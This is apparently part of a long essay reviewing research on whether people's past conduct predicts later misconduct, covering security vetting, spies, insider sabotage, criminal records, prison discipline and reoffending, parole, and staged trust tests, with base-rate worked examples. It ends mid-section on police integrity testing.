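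Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings*, looked at whether people had used a website for arranging extramarital affairs. Financial advisers who had committed professional misconduct were twice as likely as others to have used it, and so were people accused of white-collar offences by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. In an earlier draft, Griffin and colleagues reported that companies were more than twice as likely to engage in misconduct if their chief executive or finance chief had used the site. The link held after they accounted for a wide range of differences between the companies, regions and executives.

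In the interview *Marriage Cheaters More Likely to Misbehave at Work*, the researchers say their result "cuts against the view that ethics and behavior are situational". It does count against the extreme version of that view, in which private conduct is unrelated to conduct at work. But situations could still matter a great deal even with a doubled rate, and a doubled rate would help little in choosing whom to trust. If 2% of honest advisers and 4% of dishonest ones had used the site, learning that an adviser had not used it would favor honesty by a likelihood ratio of only 98/96, or 1.02. A link between affairs and misconduct also doesn't show that the affairs came first, and they could serve as a warning only if they did.

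Expensive tastes are easier for an employer to see. In the ACFE's survey, living beyond one's means was the most common warning sign, present in 39% of cases, but the survey doesn't show how many honest employees also seem to live beyond theirs. Davidson and colleagues had a comparison group and found no link between chief executives owning luxury goods and committing fraud. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because a chief executive can often afford luxuries that a bookkeeper usually can't. Davidson and colleagues also found that chief executives with expensive tastes ran companies with looser controls, which would make it easier for other employees to steal.

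## Do background checks predict harm by insiders?

Before giving someone access to secrets, governments look into that person's private life more thoroughly than most employers do. For an American security clearance, investigators check police and credit records and talk to people who know the applicant. Officials called adjudicators then apply federal guidelines that cover debts, drinking, drug use, crime, foreign ties and much else. The guidelines are based on the assumption that people with such problems are more likely to leak or sell secrets.

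Fischer's *Espionage* quotes a 1985 government commission that thought the rules for refusing clearances "beg for a firmer basis in research". The commission came after the arrest of John Walker, a US Navy radioman who had spied for the Soviet Union for about 20 years. Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* reports that police arrested Walker in 1955 for burgling a petrol station, and that a judge let him choose between jail and the armed forces.

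### Insiders who misused computers

The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, later studied current and former employees who had misused their employers' computer systems. Randazzo, Cappelli and colleagues (2004), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined cases, mostly fraud, at banks and other financial firms. Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues (2005), in a second *Insider Threat Study*, examined sabotage in several industries. All the cases dated from 1996 to 2002.

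| | Banking and finance | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 23 | 49 |
| Insiders with an earlier arrest | 27% | 30% |
| Insiders whose behaviour had already worried someone | 27% | 80% |
| Most common motive | Money (81%) | Revenge (84%) |
| Insiders who still had authorised access | 78% | 43% |

(The 27% for worrying behaviour in the banking study rises to 39% if it leaves out people about whom the researchers had no information.)

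The arrests aren't enough to support Randazzo and colleagues' conclusion that checking employees' backgrounds is important, because neither study had a control group of honest employees. The ACFE's fraud survey also lacked one. Even if only 9% of honest colleagues had an arrest, having no arrest would favour honesty by a likelihood ratio of only 91/73, or 1.25.

Reputation was no better a predictor in the banks. Managers or co-workers had considered only one of the 26 insiders untrustworthy. One man committed credit card fraud after ten years of outstanding service, when he was well paid and the top salesman in his territory.

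The saboteurs were more conspicuous. Four in five had drawn attention by turning up late, arguing with colleagues, doing poor work or behaving in similar ways. But many people who would never sabotage anything also do these things, and the researchers were looking back at people they already knew were guilty.

In 92% of the sabotage cases, a specific event or series of events triggered the insider's attack. The trigger was a dismissal in 47% of cases, a dispute with a current or former employer in 20%, and a demotion or transfer in 13%. A check at the time of hiring could not have found these events, because they hadn't happened yet. They are also poor predictors by themselves, since most people who lose their jobs don't attack their former employer's computers.

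Many of the employers could have prevented the sabotage without predicting who would commit it. In 26% of cases, the insider had left but the employer had never switched off their access. Guardianship also failed in one of the bank cases, where a currency trader who lost his bank more than $600 million had a supervisor who also ran the auditing department. When the auditors raised concerns about the trader, they were told to stop in case he became frustrated and quit.

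### When spies decide to spy

The best evidence on when insiders betray their organisations comes from espionage. In 1986 the Defense Department set up a research centre called PERSEREC to improve its vetting, and the centre built a database of American spies from public sources. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, used this database to study 150 people. They concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets planning to betray those secrets.

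A separate government project, Slammer, interviewed imprisoned spies at length. Fischer reports that none of the first 30 had taken a position of trust intending to spy. However, they had all agreed to talk, and like Cressey's embezzlers, they had reason to make their crimes look less bad.

If these accounts are right, many clearances that look like mistakes in hindsight may have been reasonable when adjudicators granted them. About a quarter of the 150 spies had a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to spy. Heuer says in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that about 75% of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage over 20 years had volunteered, or had joined a close friend who had, rather than being recruited by a foreign agent.

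Some exceptions did a great deal of damage. Larry Wu-tai Chin had apparently been working for the Chinese Communists since the 1940s when he joined the CIA in 1952, and he passed them secrets for years afterward. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Ana Montes trained with Cuban intelligence in 1985, then became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. She spied for 17 years. Such people are like the bookkeeper in the strategic view, who stays honest to get signing power. They may be more common than the database suggests, because careful planners are less likely to be caught and therefore less likely to appear in it.

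Vetting did badly at catching people who were already spying. At least six of the 150 passed a screening and kept their clearances while spying. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow from 1987 to 1992, broke off contact when the Soviet Union collapsed, and then moved into personnel security work at the FBI.

Other spies held no clearance when they began spying. In Herbig's study, this was true of 43% of the 67 people who began after 1990, up from 18% of those who began before 1980. Across the whole period, a third of the spies without clearances relied on an accomplice who had access, and some sold what they remembered from an earlier job.

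### How much opportunity explains

Herbig lists opportunity among the necessary elements of espionage, and Heuer makes it the first of four conditions, along with a motive, a way to overcome inhibitions and a triggering event. This is close to Cressey's account of embezzlers and has the same weakness. Heuer says that most people with access to secrets could betray them and many have a motive to, yet hardly any do.

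Opportunity explains more about differences between groups. Only 18 of Herbig's 209 spies were women, so there were nearly 11 men for every woman. Herbig points out that men hold about four times as many of the government and military jobs with access to secrets. If that had been true throughout the period studied, men with access would have been only about 2.7 times as likely to spy as women with access. The real difference may be smaller still, because men probably held an even larger share of these jobs in the early decades of the Cold War.

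### Looking for 100 people in 100,000

About 80% of the spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied had shown at least one of the problems in the adjudicative guidelines. But Herbig and Wiskoff say that such problems cannot predict espionage by themselves, because many people with clearances have them and very few are spies.

Suppose, for example, that an organisation has 100,000 staff, of whom 100 will one day do it serious harm. A background check flags 30% of the future offenders and 10% of everyone else. It flags 30 future offenders and 9,990 harmless people, or 10,020 in all, and clears the other 70 future offenders. The table compares this check with two better ones.

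| Share of offenders and of others flagged | Offenders flagged | Others flagged | Risk among those flagged | Risk among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 30 | 9,990 | 0.30% | 0.078% |
| 80% and 20% | 80 | 19,980 | 0.40% | 0.025% |
| 90% and 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 0.010% |

Someone who fails the first check is almost four times as likely to offend as someone who passes, so the check is informative. Yet 333 of every 334 people it flags are harmless, and passing it lowers a person's risk only slightly, from an already low 0.100% to 0.078%.

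The third check is far more accurate than the insider studies give reason to expect, but 11 of every 12 people it flags would never have done anything wrong.

A weak check can still be worth making. If the organisation filled all 100,000 jobs with people who had passed the first one, it would employ about 78 future offenders instead of 100. It would have to turn away about 11,100 applicants, or 500 for each offender it avoided. A defence ministry may think that worthwhile, since one spy can get people killed, but it would be a bad choice for a firm hiring shop assistants. In either case, the check can't justify relaxing the controls on those who pass.

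### The critical path

One response is to look for several warning signs together. Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers describe a "critical path" with four elements that tend to build up in roughly this order:

- **Predisposition.** The person brings a weakness to the job, such as a psychiatric disorder, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules or risky contacts.
- **Stressors.** Personal, professional or financial trouble puts pressure on that weakness.
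- **Concerning behaviour.** The person starts to break security rules, quarrel with colleagues or otherwise attract notice.
- **Poor organisational response.** Managers ignore the problem, investigate it badly or make it worse, for instance by dismissing the person abruptly.

Their example of Chelsea Manning, the US soldier who gave a huge number of classified documents to WikiLeaks in 2010, has all four. She had a long history of psychological problems and connections with hackers. She was bullied and had trouble in the army, which reprimanded her for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility. Her supervisor recommended discharging her, but the army deployed her. After a violent episode and a demotion, the army took away her weapon but left her access to secrets in place.

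Combining signs could help a great deal with the base-rate problem if the signs were independent. Suppose each of the four elements applies independently to 80% of future offenders and 20% of other staff. All four would then apply to 41 of the 100 offenders and about 160 of the 99,900 others. Flagging everyone with all four would miss 59 offenders, but one in five of the people flagged would be a real threat. In practice, the elements are not independent. Someone with a drinking problem is more likely to run into debt, miss work and have a manager who handles it badly, so far more than 160 harmless people would probably have all four.

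Shaw and Sellers believe that very few employees have all the factors and that good management can take people off the path. They say that the science of determining security risks "remains in its infancy" and that its ability to predict who will do harm is not well established. But they also claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". The bank's top salesman seemed normal and well adjusted until he committed fraud. If we take his fraud as proof that he wasn't, no case could count against the claim.

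Their evidence also comes mainly from known offenders. In one study they cite, 92% of insiders had experienced a bad event at work, such as a poor performance review or trouble with colleagues, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. Most people who have worked anywhere for ten years have had such an experience too. Shaw and Sellers also say that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage against critical computer systems, but about a third of the saboteurs in Keeney and colleagues' cases had been fired or laid off (59% had left their employer, and 55% of those had left this way).

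The model's last element may be its most useful, because it is the only one that employers control completely. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and attacked the company's systems several years later. He said that security staff had humiliated him when he left. That may be an excuse, but dismissing people politely takes little effort. In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw has since added the "crime scripts" that accompany an insider's actions, which give investigators something more specific to look for than a difficult personality.

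### From periodic to continuous vetting

If most insiders who do harm become untrustworthy after they are hired, it makes sense to keep checking them. The American government traditionally reinvestigated people with top secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances about every ten. Someone could go bankrupt, start drinking and sell documents between investigations. Herbig and Wiskoff recommended in 2002 that vetting concentrate more on experienced staff who already had access.

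The government has since moved to continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to anything new. The Defense Department had enrolled its cleared workforce by late 2021. As of 2026, it is the normal system for people with clearances, and agencies are still extending it to staff in less sensitive jobs.

Faster checks should catch some people sooner. Of the 84 spies in the 2002 study who acted mainly for money, about half spent it conspicuously, such as on new cars and houses they couldn't afford. But a database search is better at finding an arrest or an unpaid debt than a grudge, and grudges motivated most of the sabotage. Earl Pitts blamed his treason partly on his transfer to New York, where he couldn't live comfortably on his salary. An automated search would have had trouble distinguishing him from other FBI agents who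 found the city expensive.

Continuous vetting also repeats the base-rate problem every year. If errors were independent, a system that wrongly flags 1% of harmless staff each year would flag nearly 10% of them at least once in ten years. Staff also know they are being vetted, so a long run of clean results may partly reflect that they avoid whatever sets off an alert, as with visible supervision.

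### Criminal records in ordinary jobs

Spies and saboteurs are so rare that researchers can hardly ever follow a group of new recruits and wait for some to offend. Ordinary misconduct is common enough to study this way, so researchers can compare employees who commit it with those who don't, a comparison the insider studies lack.

In 2018, Dylan Minor, Nicola Persico and Deborah Weiss compared employees with and without criminal records in customer service and sales jobs, mostly in call centres. Those with a record were no more likely than others to lose their jobs involuntarily, and they were much less likely to quit. They were slightly more likely overall to be dismissed for misconduct, but this difference appeared only in sales jobs.

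The low quitting rate fits the strategic view. People with a record have trouble finding other work, so the job they have is worth more to them and they have more to lose by misbehaving. The difference between sales and customer service may reflect opportunity, since a salesperson on commission can gain by misleading a customer, while someone who answers complaints usually can't. If so, the record mattered only in the job with more temptation, as the interaction view predicts. However, the study wasn't designed to test that explanation.

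In a study also published in 2018, Jennifer Lundquist, Devah Pager and Eiko Strader followed about 1.3 million people who enlisted in the American military. Recruits with felony-level records were no more likely than others to leave early because of poor performance, and they rose faster and to higher ranks.

Criminal records may still be informative despite both results. The armed forces normally reject people with serious records and make exceptions only after looking closely at the whole person, so the recruits in the study were probably the most promising applicants. Constant supervision in the military could also hide differences in propensity, as the countersigning partner did. Still, the findings show that an employer who looks beyond the record can find people with convictions who perform as well as anyone else.

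### How long until an old offence stops mattering

Criminologists have also asked how long someone with a record must go without a new offence before they are no riskier than other people. In a 2006 study of young men from Philadelphia, Megan Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Shawn Bushway found that after about six or seven years without an arrest, those with an old record were only slightly more likely to offend than those with none.

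In 2009, Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura reported on people whose first arrest was in New York State in 1980. Among those arrested for burglary at 18, the risk of arrest fell to that of the general population of the same age after 3.8 years without another arrest. For robbery, this took 7.7 years. The general population includes people with records, so its level of risk is easier to reach than that of people who have never been arrested.

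Part of the decline comes from people growing out of crime. The rest comes from sorting, which lowers the average risk of those without a new conviction even if nobody changes. Suppose that half of a group of young offenders are persistent and have a 30% chance of a new conviction each year, while the other half have a 2% chance. The average risk in the first year is 16%. After seven years, 8% of the persistent offenders still have no new conviction, compared with 87% of the others. Among everyone who still has no new conviction, the risk in the next year is about 4.4%.

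In this example, seven clean years have a likelihood ratio of 87/8.2, or about 10.5, in favour of the low-risk group. The bookkeeper's ten years under tight constraints had a ratio of 1.005. The seven years are much stronger evidence because people at liberty often have unsupervised chances to steal, fight and break into houses. A persistent offender would probably have taken some of those chances and eventually been caught.

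The finding therefore supports judging people by a clean record earned outside custody, but only for the kinds of offence they had the opportunity to commit. If an applicant for the bookkeeper's job had burgled a house at 18 and had no arrests in the 17 years since, the owner could reasonably disregard the burglary when judging the risk of another. Those 17 years would be much weaker evidence about the risk of theft from the firm's account, because the applicant may never have had access to a company account.

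## Does good conduct in prison predict conduct after release?

Unlike a former burglar who goes seven years without an arrest while free, a prisoner who behaves well for seven years does so behind locked doors, with officers watching and no strangers' houses within reach. Most of those constraints end on the day of release. Few people go through such a sudden change, so release from prison is the closest human parallel to the bookkeeper's move from countersigned payments to sole signing power.

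If propensity matters most, people who break prison rules should also be the ones who break the law after release. On the opportunity view, the link should be weaker, because prisoners have no opportunity to commit some crimes, such as house burglary, and a violent wing may draw them into fights they would avoid elsewhere. On the strategic view, prisoners who can earn early release have more reason to behave before they get it than afterwards.

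Research on what predicts misconduct inside prison supports the interaction view. *Predicting Prison Misconducts* (Gendreau, Goggin and Law, 1997) pooled 39 studies and found that personal characteristics and situational factors predicted misconduct about equally well. *Predicting Infractions and Health Care Utilization in Prison* (Gonçalves, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2014) pooled 90 studies of male prisoners. It found that earlier prison misconduct, impulsiveness and youth were among the strongest personal predictors, and that infractions were more common in prisons with more gang activity. A clean disciplinary record is therefore weaker evidence of good character if the prison had little gang activity than if it had a lot.

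### From the disciplinary hearing to the next offence

Płochocka and Nomikos (2026), in *The correlation between prison misconduct and reoffending*, used records from 2011 to 2019 on 38,669 prisoners in England and Wales. They counted misconduct only if a disciplinary hearing had found it proven, and by that measure 32% of the prisoners had misbehaved over a six-month period. Within two years of release, 45% of all the prisoners had committed another proven offence.

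The odds of reoffending were 2.5 times as high for prisoners with proven misconduct as for the rest. Given those totals, about 61% of the first group reoffended and 38% of the second. Six months without proven misconduct therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favour of not reoffending, and raises the probability of not reoffending from 55% to 62%. This is modest evidence, but it is stronger than the bookkeeper's ten constrained years, which had a ratio of 1.005, because prisoners still have plenty of chances to fight, take drugs or steal from a cellmate.

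A parole board would already know much of this from the prisoner's past. When Płochocka and Nomikos compared prisoners only with others in the same band of a standard reoffending risk score, the odds ratio fell from 2.5 to about 1.6. This drop suggests that prior risk confounded the relationship, because high-risk people were more likely both to break prison rules and to reoffend. The researchers took the similar results in all three bands as a sign that it did not. In a band where half of all prisoners reoffend and a third misbehave, an odds ratio of 1.6 means that knowing a prisoner has behaved well lowers the estimated risk of reoffending only from 50% to 46%.

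The study probably also understates the link, because it treats prisoners as well behaved if they misbehaved only outside the six-month period or if staff never noticed or pursued their misconduct. The sample came from evaluations of a course for people with at least a medium risk of reoffending, so the results may not hold for other prisoners. Płochocka and Nomikos wanted to know whether misconduct could serve as an early measure of how well such courses work. They did not test how well it predicts what an individual will do.

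American research has produced similar findings. Cochran, Mears and colleagues (2014), in *Does Inmate Behavior Affect Post-Release Offending?*, studied people leaving Florida's prisons and found that those who had broken the rules, especially violently, were more likely to reoffend. Later research grouped state prisoners by how their misconduct rose or fell during their sentence. These patterns also predicted reoffending after the researchers controlled for other known risk factors. A Spanish study that adjusted for who gets sent to prison reached a similar result, and concluded that misconduct reflects both trouble adjusting to prison and the dispositions people bring with them.

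### Violence and its absence

Violent misconduct predicts reoffending more strongly than other misconduct. In the English and Welsh data, each proven violent incident multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.7, compared with 1.3 for each incident of any kind. But proven violent incidents were rare, averaging 0.08 per prisoner, so at most 8% of prisoners had at least one, and the table assumes that 8% did.

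| Record over six months | Share of prisoners | Reoffended within two years | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any proven misconduct | 32% | 61% | 1.9 for reoffending |
| No proven misconduct | 68% | 38% | 1.3 against |
| Proven violence | 8% | 65% | 2.2 for reoffending |
| No proven violence | 92% | 44% | 1.07 against |

Most of the people who reoffended had no violence on record, so a record without violence is hardly reassuring, though a record of violence is still a warning. The same is true of fraud convictions among employees.

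### Offences with no counterpart inside

Most of these studies count reoffending of every kind, which hides large differences in how much opportunity prison leaves for each crime. Someone convicted of assault can assault another prisoner, and a drug dealer can often find customers in prison. But a drunk driver has no car there, and a man who abused children is not left alone with any. If the bookkeeper went to prison for embezzlement, she would have no company account to steal from, so her good conduct there would not be evidence that she could be trusted with another employer's money.

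Płochocka and Nomikos say that the type of offence probably affects how strongly conduct in prison is linked to conduct after release, but they don't give separate results for each type. Only 453 of the 38,669 prisoners they studied, about 1%, were fraudsters.

Sexual offending is a difficult intermediate case. *Examining the Relationship Between Prison Sexual Misconduct and Sexual Recidivism* cites an American federal case about a prisoner who kept making sexual threats and exposing himself despite repeated punishment. It argues that using such conduct to judge the risk of later sex crimes needs more research to support it, because public safety and the prisoner's liberty are at stake. Persisting when officers are watching and punishment is likely suggests a strong propensity. The absence of such conduct is much weaker evidence of a low propensity, since the prisoner may have had no access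 to the kind of victim he would choose.

### What Georgia's parole board could tell

Parole boards have more information than a disciplinary record, but their accuracy in judging risk is hard to measure. They hold prisoners they consider dangerous for longer, and the extra time may itself change how those prisoners behave after release. The economist Ilyana Kuziemko (2013), in *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?*, found a way to separate the effect of the extra time from the risk the prisoners already posed.

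In March 1981 the governor of Georgia ordered the state's prisons to free several hundred beds for inmates from overcrowded local jails. The prisons released non-violent inmates in order of the release dates the parole board had already set, until they had enough room. Some people went home days early and others many months early. As a result, two men could each have served 12 months even though the board had set 12 months for one and 17 for the other.

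Among 519 of these inmates, Kuziemko found that, for the same time served, each extra month the board had recommended was associated with a chance of returning to prison within three years that was about 3.6 percentage points higher. The second man would have been about 18 points more likely to return than the first. Each month actually served reduced the chance by about 3.3 points.

The board's recommendations reflected more than prisoners' criminal records. When Kuziemko controlled for age, offence, employment and earlier prison terms, the link between the recommendations and reoffending fell by less than a quarter, though it became less statistically certain. The board may have learned something from prisoners' conduct, but Kuziemko could not test this because Georgia did not start recording infractions and completed courses until well after 1981.

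### When good behaviour stopped paying

A later rule change in Georgia provided a test of the strategic view. People convicted of certain offences after 1997, mostly robbery and assault, had to serve at least 90% of their sentences. Before the change, the average prisoner in this group already served nearly that much, but a minority got out far earlier. The rule removed the chance of such early release while adding only about two months to the average time served.

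Kuziemko compared the change in this group with the change among prisoners the rule did not cover. The figures below are adjusted for differences in age, criminal history and other characteristics.

| Outcome | Average | Change after the rule, relative to other prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to prison within three years | 21.9% | +6.5 points |
| Infractions per year, all prisoners | 0.94 | +0.05 (not significant) |
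| Infractions per year, without the worst 2% | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| Courses completed per year | 0.58 | −0.13 |

The result for infractions depends on leaving out the most disruptive prisoners. This is somewhat justified, because they had little hope of early parole under either system. The fall in completed courses is less certain, because prisons were getting better at recording completions during the same years and the result disappears under one reasonable adjustment for trends.

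Conduct in prison seems to have worsened slightly once good behaviour could no longer help prisoners get parole, as the strategic view predicts. The share of prisoners with at least one infraction rose by 2.4 percentage points, from about 57%. If that is typical, only about one clean record in 18 had depended on the hope of parole. The proportion could be much larger in a system that offers bigger reductions in time served for good behaviour, since most of these prisoners never had much to gain.

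The rise in reoffending is harder to explain if prisoners only pretend to reform. They would stop pretending on release under either system, so removing the reward for pretending should have changed how they behaved in prison but not how often they reoffended. Some prisoners must have made lasting changes because they had a reason to try. Kuziemko can't tell what made the difference, and suggests it may have been something the prison didn't record, such as renewed contact with family.

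Evidence from other states provides some support. In a study reported by GCN (2024), another law requiring prisoners to serve most of their sentences raised their chance of returning to prison within three years by 4.8 percentage points, or 23%. Washington State let eligible non-violent prisoners earn half off their sentences instead of a third. They went on to commit fewer new felonies than similar prisoners had before the change, but no fewer violent felonies. That fits the incentive explanation, but shorter sentences may also have helped.

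Rewarding good conduct may therefore be worthwhile for a parole board even if it makes the record slightly less informative.

### How PATTERN weighs a disciplinary record

American federal prisons use a formula called PATTERN to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Congress required such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards earlier release for every 30 days of approved courses or activities, and those who stay in PATTERN's two lowest risk categories can earn 15.

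The tool adds points for risk factors and subtracts them for things like completed courses. It has separate versions for men and women, and for predicting any reoffending and violent reoffending. The table gives the most points each version can add for age, criminal history and prison discipline. Discipline covers how many incident reports a person has, how serious they were and how recent they are.

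| Version | Age | Criminal history | Discipline | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any reoffending | 35 | 40 | 9 | 109 |
| Men, violent reoffending | 20 | 15 | 9 | 71 |
| Women, any reoffending | 30 | 40 | 12 | 102 |
| Women, violent reoffending | 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |

Suppose the bookkeeper enters federal prison at 45 with a high school diploma, no drug problem and no earlier record. On the women's general version she scores −3, which is minimum risk. The worst possible disciplinary record would raise her score to 9, which is still low risk. A 24-year-old with the same education, no drug problem and the longest category of criminal history scores 55, which is high risk, even with a spotless disciplinary record.

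The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) checked the formula against 40,293 people who left federal prisons in the year to September 2019. Within three years, 10% of the men in the minimum-risk category were back in custody or rearrested, compared with 31% at low risk, 59% at medium and 78% at high. A randomly chosen man who reoffended had a 77.5% chance of having a higher score at his last assessment than a randomly chosen man who didn't, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

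The figure for men's scores from their first assessment is 73.9%. So including everything that changed during the sentence, such as discipline, courses and age, improved the prediction by less than four percentage points. Ageing accounted for about a third of the average fall in men's scores.

Each point on the men's general version was associated with roughly 5% higher odds of reoffending. If points for discipline are as informative as the others, going from a clean disciplinary record to the worst one multiplies the odds by about 1.6, which is close to the English and Welsh figure for prisoners of similar prior risk. The full range of points for age multiplies the odds by about 5.5, and the full range for criminal history by about 7.

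The violent version is less useful for picking out individuals. About two-thirds of the men it placed in the higher-risk categories were not rearrested for violence within three years. The general versions also overestimated the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. This may be partly because arrests, the measure of reoffending, depend on policing as well as conduct. The prison service has been working on a measure based on convictions.

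Everyone in this sample left prison before January 2020, when PATTERN scores began to affect release, so they had no reason to take a course to improve their score. Later prisoners have that reason, and a completed course may now be weaker evidence of a wish to change than it was when the Institute tested the formula.

### Days out and open prisons

Some prisoners build up a record while they have more freedom. In England and Wales, governors can release prisoners temporarily to work or visit family, and open prisons have so little physical security that they rely largely on prisoners choosing to stay. A prisoner on a day out passes pubs, shops and perhaps old friends, so temporary release can test conduct that can't be tested in a cell.

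In 2018, Joseph Hillier and Aidan Mews of the Ministry of Justice reported that prisoners who had more temporary releases reoffended less after leaving prison. But governors release the people they already trust. Suppose half of 1,000 prisoners would reoffend, and a governor approves 300 for temporary release, only a quarter of whom would reoffend. Then 25% of the approved group and 61% of the others reoffend, even if the temporary releases had no effect on the prisoners and revealed nothing about them. Researchers can adjust for age and criminal history, but not for what a governor noticed in conversation.

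The governor may learn little from the day out itself. If six of the 300 fail to return on time, and all six would have reoffended, the risk of reoffending falls only from 25% among all 300 to 23.5% among the remaining 294. Those 294 also knew that returning late could delay their final release.

The economists Giovanni Mastrobuoni and Daniele Terlizzese studied Bollate, an open prison near Milan. They largely avoided the selection problem because overcrowding in other prisons helped determine who moved to Bollate and when. People who spent more of their sentences there reoffended less. This is good evidence that open conditions can change how people behave after release, but it does not show that a governor could use a clean record at Bollate to identify the prisoners who would have stayed honest anyway.

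## Can trust be tested by widening access in steps?

Instead of countersigning every payment or handing over the whole account, the owner could let the bookkeeper sign alone for small sums at first, and for larger ones if nothing goes wrong. The owner could also stage a temptation and watch what she does, or audit some of her payments without warning.

### Starting small

Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models a long-term partnership in which neither side knows whether the other can be trusted. The partners jointly decide how much is at stake, and each can cooperate or betray the other as time passes. Low early stakes limit the damage from a betrayal while the partners learn about each other. But an untrustworthy partner reveals herself early only if she loses something by waiting for the higher stakes.

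A two-stage example shows how much depends on this. Suppose an untrustworthy bookkeeper will steal once, and the owner will notice and dismiss her, but she will keep the money. In the first year she can sign alone for up to $5,000, and in the second for up to $100,000. Let δ be what a dollar next year is worth to her now, allowing for impatience and for the chance that the promotion never comes. She steals in the first year only if

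5,000 > δ × 100,000

which means that δ must be below 0.05. Anyone more patient passes the first stage and takes $100,000 in the second.

A higher first limit exposes more thieves, but each of them steals more money. The table assumes that 90% of bookkeepers are trustworthy and that the others' values of δ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| First-year limit | Thieves exposed in the first year | Average loss per untrustworthy bookkeeper | Confidence after a clean first year |
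|---|---|---|---|
| No trial year | 0% | $100,000 | 90% |
| $5,000 | 5% | $95,250 | 90.5% |
| $50,000 | 50% | $75,000 | 94.7% |
| $80,000 | 80% | $84,000 | 97.8% |

The $5,000 trial barely reduces the average loss. The loss is lowest when the first limit is half the final one, and even then it falls by only a quarter.

A small trial would catch more thieves if most were impulsive, as Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory implies. It would still miss the patient thieves described in the strategic view.

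Adding more steps helps only if the limit rises slowly. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, a thief gains by waiting whenever δ*g* is more than 1. For someone with a δ of 0.8, the limit can rise by at most 25% a year, so going from $5,000 to $100,000 takes more than 13 years. For someone with a δ of 0.95, it takes 58 years. Monthly steps don't shorten this, because a thief discounts a gain less for a month's wait than for a year's.

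Few owners would keep to such a schedule. After two clean years, both the owner and an honest bookkeeper would probably want to skip ahead, and a thief who expects this has more reason to wait. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson (1999) finds that good and bad partners can be told apart quickly in some equilibria, but not when they can renegotiate.

### Choosing the stakes in the laboratory

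Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, used a two-stage prisoner's dilemma to test starting small. In each stage, players either took that stage's tokens for themselves or gave their partner three times as many. The two stages had ten tokens in total. With four in the first stage and six in the second, a player could take 4 or give 12, then take 6 or give 18.

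In five sessions from an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, a computer divided the tokens between the stages at random. In three new sessions, both players proposed a division and the computer picked one of the proposals. Either way, pairs earned most with roughly a third of the tokens in the first stage and two-thirds in the second. The players gradually discovered this. In the 20-round sessions, the share of players who usually proposed a smaller first stage rose from 36% in the first six rounds to 54% in the last six.

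When the stages were of similar size, pairs in the later rounds earned about 19% more if the players, rather than the computer, had chosen the division. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that people learn something about a partner's character from the stakes the partner proposes. A bookkeeper's request for a low limit at first may therefore be a good sign to the owner, at least until dishonest applicants learn to do the same.

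The experiment is better evidence that starting small encourages cooperation than that it exposes bad partners. According to the theory behind it, moving tokens to the second stage gives players who plan to defect there more reason to cooperate in the first. First-stage cooperation then predicts second-stage behavior less well, even while total earnings rise. The players also had no long wait between stages, so holding off on defecting took almost no patience.

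### Police integrity tests

A staged temptation can offer a large prize without putting much money at risk. Police forces call this an integrity test. *Preventing Police Corruption* (Newham, 2003) describes a New York version in which undercover staff fake a car accident and the driver leaves for medical treatment. An officer then has to list the car's contents, which include cash or drugs, while a hidden camera records what happens.

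Tests of officers already under suspicion can be far more elaborate. Two undercover officers might rent a flat as a married couple and stage several quarrels over a few weeks, so that the police who respond get used to them. After the last quarrel, the couple leave the suspect alone in the flat with cash lying around.

The published results vary widely:

| Programme | Tests | Failures | Criminal failures |
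|---|---|---|---|
| New York, internal report for 2002 | 486 | 54 (11%) | 15 (3%) |
| New York, chief's account in 2003 | About 1,000 a year | 41–50 (4–5%) | 12–13 (about 1%) |
| New South Wales, up to 1999 | 90 | 37% | Not given separately |

The 2002 figures come from Baker and McGinty (2010), who reported on the New York department's internal documents for *The New York Times*. The second row comes from what Charles Campisi, the head of internal affairs, told the conference Newham describes. It is unclear why the two differ, but Campisi has said he prefers that nobody know how many tests there are.

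Most of the failures in 2002 were breaches of procedure, so the 11% is not an estimate of how many officers would steal. The Australian rate is higher at least partly because the New South Wales police tested only people they had reason to suspect. Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing* reports that only 27% of those operations ended in a clear pass. The remaining 36% were inconclusive, abandoned or sent for further investigation.

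Passing a test may also be weak evidence of honesty. DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a guide from a Geneva centre that advises on police reform, cites the accounting firm KPMG's 1996 review of New York's random tests. In 15 of the 40 tests reviewed, the officers did not appear to notice the bait. Suppose that a corrupt officer who notices the bait steals it half the time, and that honest officers always pass. A corrupt officer then passes 69% of tests, so an honest officer is about 1.45 times as likely to pass as a corrupt one. If half of the corrupt officers who notice the bait also realise that it is a test and leave it alone, the ratio falls to about 1.19.

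### When officers expect a test

New York's police department wants officers to think that any encounter could be a test. Campisi said that officers in a survey guessed there were about 6,000 tests a year, roughly six times the number he gave. Internal affairs was delighted when a union leader threatened to warn members about the tests and tell them to follow the rules at all times.

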